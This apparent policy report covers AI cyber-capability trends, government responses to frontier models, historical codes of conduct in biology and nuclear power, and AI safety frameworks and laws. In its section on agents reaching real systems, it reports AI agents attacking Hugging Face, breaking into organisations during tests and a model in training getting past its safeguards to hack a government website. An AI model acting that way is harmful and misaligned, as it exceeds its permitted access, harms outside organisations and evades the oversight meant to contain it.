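### AISI's estimates of hacking ability

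The AI Security Institute's measurements allow a stricter test because they are numerical. In November 2025 its researchers estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. They published this figure in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as an upper bound on the doubling time, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

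The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026. A sixteenfold rise takes four doublings, so the revision reduced the warning time from 32 months to about 19. The revision came only three months after the first estimate, and a hospital that had planned its new computer systems around that estimate would have had 13 fewer months to prepare.

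Some of this change may be due to the method. The first estimate included models from early 2023, while the second began in late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps. Leaving out the slower early years would shorten the doubling time even if the recent pace had not changed. However, AISI's analysis of METR's separate data on software tasks found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which supports the faster figure.

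Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. AISI's researchers had already checked whether their February estimate depended too much on any one model. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when they left out any one of them. This showed that the past trend was steady, but it couldn't rule out a later change.

AISI could not tell how far the new models had exceeded the trend because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process per task. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that researchers could not calculate a time horizon. The results also do not show how models would perform against well-defended organisations, because AISI's larger simulated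 networks are undefended and the attacker starts with access.

Experts outside government have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with good forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. British officials had observed in 2023 that the pace of AI had surprised both forecasters and machine-learning experts.

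If estimates of the pace of change are usually too slow, officials can correct for that. An official who had halved AISI's first doubling time as a precaution would have planned for 16 months of warning instead of 32, and the revised figure was 19. But halving every estimate would be a mistake, because some are already too early. The forecast that training data would run out by 2026 was one of these, and halving its three-year horizon would have made it even less accurate.

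### Claude Mythos Preview and the American agencies

British testers examined Mythos Preview before its release in spring 2026. It was the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI published a warning. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later acknowledged that hacking abilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", according to a press report reposted on longform.social.

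American agencies had to improvise, according to the Institute for Progress. The White House hastily set up a task force in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Only some federal agencies could use the model. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still could not use it to look for weaknesses before attackers found them.

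The institute argues that the government had received more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave much of the monitoring to US CAISI, but the plan only made recommendations, and US CAISI had a budget of about $15m. The institute calculates that the United States would spend $850m a year on such a body if it spent the same share of its national budget as Britain does.

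The institute was campaigning for a larger budget for US CAISI when it published this account, so it had a reason to emphasise how unprepared the government was. The agencies could confirm or deny its claims about the task force, the bank meeting and the missing access, but "largely unprepared" is the institute's own judgment.

The administration also deserves some credit. Before the release, it had asked Congress for $27m for US CAISI in 2027, including $16m for faster testing of frontier models and other new work. Its officials responded within days, and warning the banks was sensible. But they were still deciding who should meet and who should have access, which a plan could have settled beforehand.

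Britain did somewhat better at turning its early knowledge into practical help. Its National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI models to find weaknesses. Whether many organisations followed that advice would be a better measure of the warning's value than the advice itself.

### AI agents reach real systems

AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

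Other cases followed. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model in training had got past its safeguards and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

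These incidents range in seriousness from an unfinished visa form, which wastes an official's time, to a break-in, which may expose private information. But in each case the developer was still testing or training the models, a stage that Hassabis's plan for tests shortly before release would not cover.

The American government responded case by case at first. Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. Incident reporting is now a central priority for his task force. Compulsory reports would let officials notice problems shared by several companies, which a single victim cannot detect alone.

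Britain's Budget of 28 October promised £40m for a permanent National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security. If the unit works as planned, an organisation under attack from an unidentified AI agent will be able to call it, and investigators will not have to rely on the developer to discover its own mistake.

The timing suggests that the attacks did more than the forecasts to produce this unit. In October 2023 officials described agents hijacking computing power, but three years later there was still no such unit. Ministers announced one 107 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

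On a more favourable interpretation, the forecasts may have improved the response even though they did not start it. Warnings about advanced AI helped persuade ministers to create AISI in 2023, and without it Britain would have had far fewer people who understood what the agents had done. Fifteen weeks is also fast for a government to design and fund a new unit. The forecasts' effect is hard to prove because nobody can observe how Britain would have reacted without AISI.

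Governments can act much faster when a warning is specific. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Each site's owner knew which software was at risk and could switch the site off without waiting for anyone else. Nobody has such a clear task when the warning is that AI agents may become dangerous in the late 2020s.

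### Why warnings fail

A warning can fail because nobody is required to respond to it. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to test their policies. This shows that officials read the scenarios, but a department can find a weakness in its policy and leave the policy unchanged. In 2023 British officials predicted that regulation around the world was "highly likely failing to anticipate future developments", but no particular official was responsible for preventing that failure.

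Even a named official needs a trigger agreed in advance. Suppose American officials had agreed in 2025 that when a model first completed a full simulated attack on a company network, the infrastructure agency would get access to the model within 48 hours and bank regulators would get a briefing within a week. The British test of Mythos Preview would then have triggered both steps. Officials might sometimes act on a model that turned out to be harmless, but the result would be a few unnecessary meetings.

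Secrecy also delays the response. British officials recognised in 2023 that developers know more than anyone else about their next models, and the Institute for Progress says competition keeps much of that knowledge private. Governments hold back information too. AISI did not publish its February estimate until May, so for about three months an outsider relying on its published work would have used a doubling time of eight months. The full version of the first 2030 scenarios is dated January 2024 but did not appear until April 2025.

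Some secrecy is necessary, since an attacker could learn from a detailed account of how a model broke into a network. Governments could keep the test details private and still publish figures such as doubling times within days, because those figures would not help anyone hack.

False alarms make officials less willing to listen, even when acting on an uncertain warning would be worthwhile. A £5m precaution that would prevent £100m of damage if the danger is real is worth taking when the chance of the danger is above 5%. A scanning team could be wrong 19 times out of 20 and the government would still break even. But a minister who has paid for 19 useless precautions will probably ignore the next warning, and newspapers will criticise the waste. It helps to start with cheap steps, such as checking emergency contacts, and delay expensive ones until there is better evidence.

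### A record that would settle the question

To make their accuracy measurable, scanners would have to publish forecasts with probabilities and dates. For example, they might forecast a 70% chance that an AI agent will break into a real hospital by the end of 2027. They should also define a break-in and name who will decide whether one has occurred.

An auditor could then use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

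score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average over perhaps 50 forecasts would show whether the scanners did better than that, and whether they beat a simple rule such as assuming last year's trend will continue.

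This method ignores dangers that nobody thought to forecast, so the auditor should also list the most serious AI incidents each year and check how many the scanners had warned about. The list should include incidents that caused little damage, since they may have stayed small only by luck.

To measure whether anyone acted on the warnings, the government would need to keep a second record. For each warning, it would list the date it arrived, the official responsible, what that official decided and when the government acted, if it did. The record would include decisions to do nothing, since these are sometimes right. After a few years, anyone could see how often governments acted before the harm rather than after it.

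Even then, a department might have taken the same precautions without the warning. Officials could test this cheaply by recording their plans before a briefing and again a month later. If the plans rarely change, the government should fix how it uses warnings before it pays for more of them.

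## How biology and nuclear power turned codes of conduct into practice

Biologists and nuclear power companies have worked under codes of conduct for nearly 50 years, long enough to show what makes people follow one. Both codes began voluntarily, after people in each field became alarmed about their own work. They lasted because a funder, an insurer or a regulator could penalize those who ignored them.

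### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying a cancer virus's genes might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The committee had no power to punish anyone, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

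The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Almost everyone there agreed that each experiment needed a plan for containment. Physical containment used sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers published the agreed principles that June.

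The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required stronger containment for riskier experiments, banned some experiments and made institutions set up local biosafety committees. Only the disapproval of colleagues had backed the Asilomar statement, but a professor who ignored the NIH guidelines could cost the whole university its grants.

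*Pathogen Security*, an article on biological safety rules, credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by being "proactive".

Guidelines are also easier to change than laws, and NIH relaxed its own over the following years as experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. But by avoiding legislation, scientists left companies free to ignore the rules, although many chose to follow them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered private laboratories too, and passed none of them.

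Some towns filled the gap with their own laws. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed one in 1977, and others nearby followed. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, finds that academics resented rules made by councils with no technical expertise, while biotechnology firms and their investors welcomed the rules. A firm about to build a laboratory wanted to know what the town would allow. The number of local laws therefore kept growing even as fear of the research faded.

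### What Asilomar left out

The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to do the experiments safely, but not whether anyone should alter human genes. They also set aside the use of the technique in weapons, which *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls one of the most significant but under-studied aspects of the meeting. Critics argue that the organisers reduced a public question to the part scientists could manage themselves. Berg later gave these critics some support when he wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

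A narrow agenda made agreement easier. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, opposed the pause and did not want the meeting to adopt any declaration. A debate about weapons or human genes might have given them more allies.

Governments dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years with a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The Asilomar rules would not have prevented this, since they protected the public from careless scientists rather than hostile governments.

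AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to write their own principles. The criticism of the biologists' earlier meeting there also applies to any code that AI engineers write alone. They might agree on how to test a model without asking whether the public wants it built.

### How well local committees work

The current NIH guidelines require an institution to register its biosafety committee and to report serious accidents and violations within 30 days. It must report some exposures immediately, including any possible exposure in the two highest-security types of laboratory, according to an NIH (2026) comparison of the current and proposed rules.

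The committee knows the laboratories and can visit them easily, but most of its members usually work for the institution whose research they review. Reporting an accident may embarrass their employer or delay a colleague's project. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The university did not tell the federal authorities for more than a year, until a campaign group requested its records. It later paid a $1m penalty under a law on dangerous pathogens. That law gave the government a stronger remedy than grant conditions alone.

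One case does not show how committees usually perform, and nobody can count the accidents they have prevented. NIH evidently sees room for improvement, since in August 2026 it proposed standard forms for committee minutes and accident reports and asked how well its enforcement works (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The draft would also cover naturally occurring pathogens. The current guidelines apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory growing an unmodified virus can fall outside them.

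The draft would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for it, so a university could not avoid the rules by funding an experiment with a private donation. The draft would not cover companies that receive no NIH funding.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading through the air. Scientists do them to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but an altered strain could escape or help someone make a weapon. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The US government has changed its policy repeatedly since then, without binding laboratories that take no federal money:

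| Date | Federal action | Laboratories with no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Reviews of research on listed pathogens that someone could misuse | Not covered |
| October 2014 | Pause in new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Asked to pause voluntarily |
| December 2017 | End of the pause, with case-by-case review before funding | Not covered |
| May 2024 | One broader policy to replace the earlier ones, from May 2025 | Not covered |
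| May 2025 | Executive order suspending funding and ordering a new policy | A strategy due within 180 days |
| July 2026 | Ban on funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research | "Strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight |

The newest rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists applying for federal money must declare in writing whether their work could make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it resist treatment. If it might, a panel at their institution assesses the risk, and a national review body advises the funding agency. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations of no such risk. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

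An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that a false declaration could expose it to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the government.

This much power over research can do harm if the rules are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) warned that the policy would hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

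Private laboratories remain the largest gap. The 2025 order gave the White House science office until about 1 November that year to produce a strategy for them, but the July 2026 policy promises only that a working group will explore the options. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law. In November 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described this as work to be done. The policy also generally permits purely computational research, so a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer but not use federal money to make it.

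### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Companies that had done nothing wrong suffered along with the plant's owner. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended.

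INPO monitors data from every American nuclear plant and periodically sends a team to each one. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch people at work as well as checking equipment. When they find a serious weakness, the plant's managers have to respond. In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

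INPO gives each plant a rating but does not publish it. Staff can admit mistakes to the inspectors without the press reporting them. The heads of the other companies learn the ratings, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. But the public cannot check whether INPO is too lenient.

INPO membership is legally voluntary, but a company would find it hard to stay out. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that one mutual insurer, owned by the nuclear companies, provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. The companies also share the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson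 Act, which requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from one exceeds its owner's liability insurance.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives more force to criticism from INPO, the industry's own safety body. INPO had complained for years about Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the directors of the company that ran it, and the company's top executives left.

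### What INPO has achieved

The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Plants also became more reliable, and Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. According to an INPO executive, even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m, so an operator that avoids one a year has a good commercial reason to follow INPO's advice.

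INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. INPO's reviews also failed to catch at least one serious danger in time, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

The two bodies originally worked side by side. In 1991 GAO, Congress's auditor, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC now plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture as part of the justification.

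That reasoning is weaker for newcomers, which have no plants running yet and so have not seen the savings that persuaded older companies. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and an adviser to one thought it was too early to commit to a system built around large reactors.

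The oil industry's experience suggests that it matters how an industry sets up its safety institute. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling to supplement government oversight (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The commission wanted it kept apart from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the industry put its new safety centre inside that group.

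### Whether the same conditions exist in AI

NIH could enforce its guidelines because universities needed its money. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a grant condition could bind a university team that studies AI but would hardly affect OpenAI or Google. Governments have more influence as customers than as funders. The Pentagon, for example, could refuse to buy from a developer that failed an inspection, though the developer would keep the rest of its business.

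Insurers could provide the missing pressure if AI developers, like nuclear companies, could not operate without insurance. Trout's proposal for compulsory cover would impose that requirement. But insurers would also need a trusted inspector, and AI has no equivalent of INPO yet.

Software is harder to inspect than a reactor. A reactor stays in one place and does the same job for decades, whereas a company may replace an AI model before an inspector has finished the report. A model is also a file, so once its developer publishes it or a thief steals it, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and inspecting the original developer no longer helps. People can copy a virus's genetic sequence just as easily, but they still need a laboratory to make the virus. A code of conduct for AI therefore has to cover security and testing before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

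Finding inspectors is another difficulty. Nuclear companies often serve different regions, so they lose little by letting a colleague from elsewhere see how they train their operators. David Victor, a policy professor on INPO's advisory board, doubts that AI developers, who compete for the same customers, would lend out their best staff or risk their trade secrets. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), he suggests hiring engineers who worry about alignment and paying them well enough to stay.

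A code should be easier to start in AI because there are few leading developers. Victor would begin with the large companies working in the United States, then expand. But the nuclear start-ups show that a code can keep its established members for decades and still fail to attract newer companies. The problem could be worse in AI, where developers of free models are only months behind the leaders and some are in China.

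It is less clear whether one AI company's accident would hurt the rest. A disaster might turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. After a smaller failure, customers might just move to a rival. Victor thinks that probably no incident so far has been serious enough to produce a strong system of self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did begin planning a standards body within months of the Hugging Face attack, but following its rules would be much harder for them than planning it.

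Victor also argues that government can no longer credibly step in if companies fail to regulate themselves. That seems too strong, since export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its best models in June 2026. But officials used that power suddenly and for their own reasons. The NRC can close a plant that breaks published rules, so plant operators know what to avoid. To put similar pressure on AI developers, a government would need the legal power to stop a model's use and would have to announce in advance which failures would lead it to do so.

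## How codes of conduct for AI spread across sectors and how well they are kept

AI developers have had written codes of conduct for less than ten years, and for most of that time nobody could penalize a company that broke one. That began to change in 2025, when the European Union and California turned some of the companies' own promises into legal duties. Most large Western developers now publish safety frameworks, but it is hard to find out whether they follow them or whether the frameworks make anyone safer.

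### Researchers, funders and officials

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2017 meeting at Asilomar where AI researchers drew up 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the people there. Some principles concern systems far beyond those of the time. Examples include the principles that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and that systems that can improve themselves should be under strict control. The wording was so broad that a researcher could sign without changing anything at work. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

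Conference organisers had more influence because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss their work's possible effects on society, including harmful ones. A year later it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, and it has since adopted a code of ethics. Reviewers can refer a troubling paper for a separate ethics review. But the authors have finished the research by then, and a company that keeps its work secret avoids these checks.

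Research funders can require an ethics review before a project starts. Stanford University's HAI institute, for example, withholds some of its grants until applicants complete an "ethics and society review", in which they describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several disciplines then responds. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. These answers were self-reported, but few other AI codes have even this much evidence of changed behaviour.

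The British government has a code for the software that public bodies use. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department publishes a form explaining what a tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. Ministers made the standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The standard covers everyday tools rather than frontier AI, but the small number of records suggests that making a code compulsory achieves little if nobody checks who has complied.

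### From testing promises to safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. But no company had to announce in advance what it would do if a test went badly.

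In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model needs before release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. For example, a developer might decide that a model is dangerous once it can guide a biology student through growing a deadly virus, and promise not to release such a model until its filters block 999 of every 1,000 test requests for that kind of help.

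*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should also state the largest risk it would accept, as a probability and severity of harm. Otherwise nobody outside the company can judge whether blocking 999 requests is enough.

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to adopt frameworks of this kind. Ritchie and colleagues found that the commitments drew on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company agreed to assess its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong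 commitment to put preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave the companies until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

Two other codes reached more companies but required less of them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but did not commit to publishing thresholds at which they would stop. In October 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies issued an international code for developers of advanced AI, with 11 commitments on matters such as risk management and transparency. Since 2025, developers have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire on how they apply the code, and the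 OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but the OECD does not inspect the companies to verify them.

### When the promise became law

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models may pose systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives developers a way to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either. A company that does not sign still has to obey the act, but must show its compliance another way.

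The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework, keep it up to date and send it to the Commission's AI Office. The signatory must examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. Before putting a model on the European market, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It usually has to bring in outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted. The public may see only a summary of these documents.

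The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. It applies mainly to developers that have annual revenue above $500m and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The framework must also cover models that a developer uses internally, which matters because the worst incidents of 2026 began inside companies' own tests.

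A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1m per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out, however, that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover but lets the developer choose the thresholds. If a company promises to block 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, it breaks that promise by blocking only 990, but the same result would probably not violate a promise of "appropriate" filters. The fine could therefore encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. It is also small compared with the European maximum, which would be $600m for a company with turnover of $20bn.

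States kept passing such laws after President Trump tried to curb them with an executive order in December 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further by requiring safety audits, and California has followed its first law with others that create a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

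| Code or law | What a developer had to do about a safety framework | Penalty for not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Nothing specific | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nothing, though it had to report on safety tests | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish one by February 2025 | Bad publicity |
| EU code, 2025 | Write one and send it to the AI Office | Since August 2026, fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
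| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish one and follow it | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish one and follow it | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations |

In less than four years, the framework went from one company's idea to a legal requirement. Lawmakers could move this quickly because companies had already shown that they could write such documents. The companies' early choices also shaped the laws, which still let companies set most of the thresholds.

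### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what each company itself had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

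The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but these scores cannot average more than 21%, so the lower figure must be the right one. Among the other results that Wang and colleagues highlight, the lowest was 34%, for the commitment to reward outsiders who report faults. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

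By contrast, every company had published a description of its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies did not make models that generate these and got the points anyway. Companies therefore seem to have been better at keeping promises that helped them sell products or required no work.

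A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Companies had not agreed to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some secrecy about how they guard model weights is also sensible, since a thief could use the details. But the researchers scored vague commitments generously. For example, they gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

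The study also cannot show what the commitments changed. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing them. Wang and colleagues blame the White House for part of this uncertainty because it set up no system to monitor the commitments. They recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment six months after making it.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

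The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a month after the deadline, lists 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025, METR listed 12. Twenty companies had signed by then, four of them after the summit, so 60% had kept their promise to publish.

IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six companies had published nothing: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral also signed the EU code, so the AI Office may hold an unpublished framework from the company.

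Three of the 12 companies that published frameworks already had them before the summit, so the commitments can have led at most nine of the 17 signatories that started without one to publish. Six of the nine, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did so in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The timing is fairly good evidence that a public deadline made companies act, even with no penalty for missing it.

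### What the frameworks contain

A published framework may commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with aviation is harsh, because AI risk management is so new. They calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have improved their frameworks a great deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing practices would have scored 75% but the median framework scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving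 internal auditors.

The frameworks were particularly weak on the dangers that worry long-term safety researchers. Most offered almost no process for finding dangers that nobody had yet listed. For loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which left them free to decide later.

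Several companies compared the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models. A model adds little danger if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if each company may take as much risk as its riskiest rival, all of them can lower their standards when one does.

These scores measure developers' documents, not their behaviour. A developer could ignore its own excellent framework, or take great care but publish only a vague one.

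### The latest safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to measure more of what companies do. Twice a year, a panel of outside experts grades leading developers, most recently nine companies in six areas of safety. The institute hopes that embarrassing comparisons will push companies to improve. The panel based its previous grades, in December 2025, on public documents and a survey that five of the eight companies graded had completed, according to Fortune (2025).

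In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The same three companies led the December edition with similar grades, but every company in that edition received a D or an F for its plans to keep superintelligence safe.

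Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it gained one of those places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so the rise is weaker evidence that public pressure works than it might seem. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it may prefer a strict panel. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, especially since Wang and colleagues and SaferAI also put Anthropic at or near the top.

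A high safety grade is not evidence that a company's models are under control. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) ranked OpenAI first of nine companies on risk assessment for its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Within days, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic, which ranked first overall, also broke into outside organisations. Both companies run many agents and disclosed what had happened, so they may not be more dangerous than developers with worse grades.

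### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

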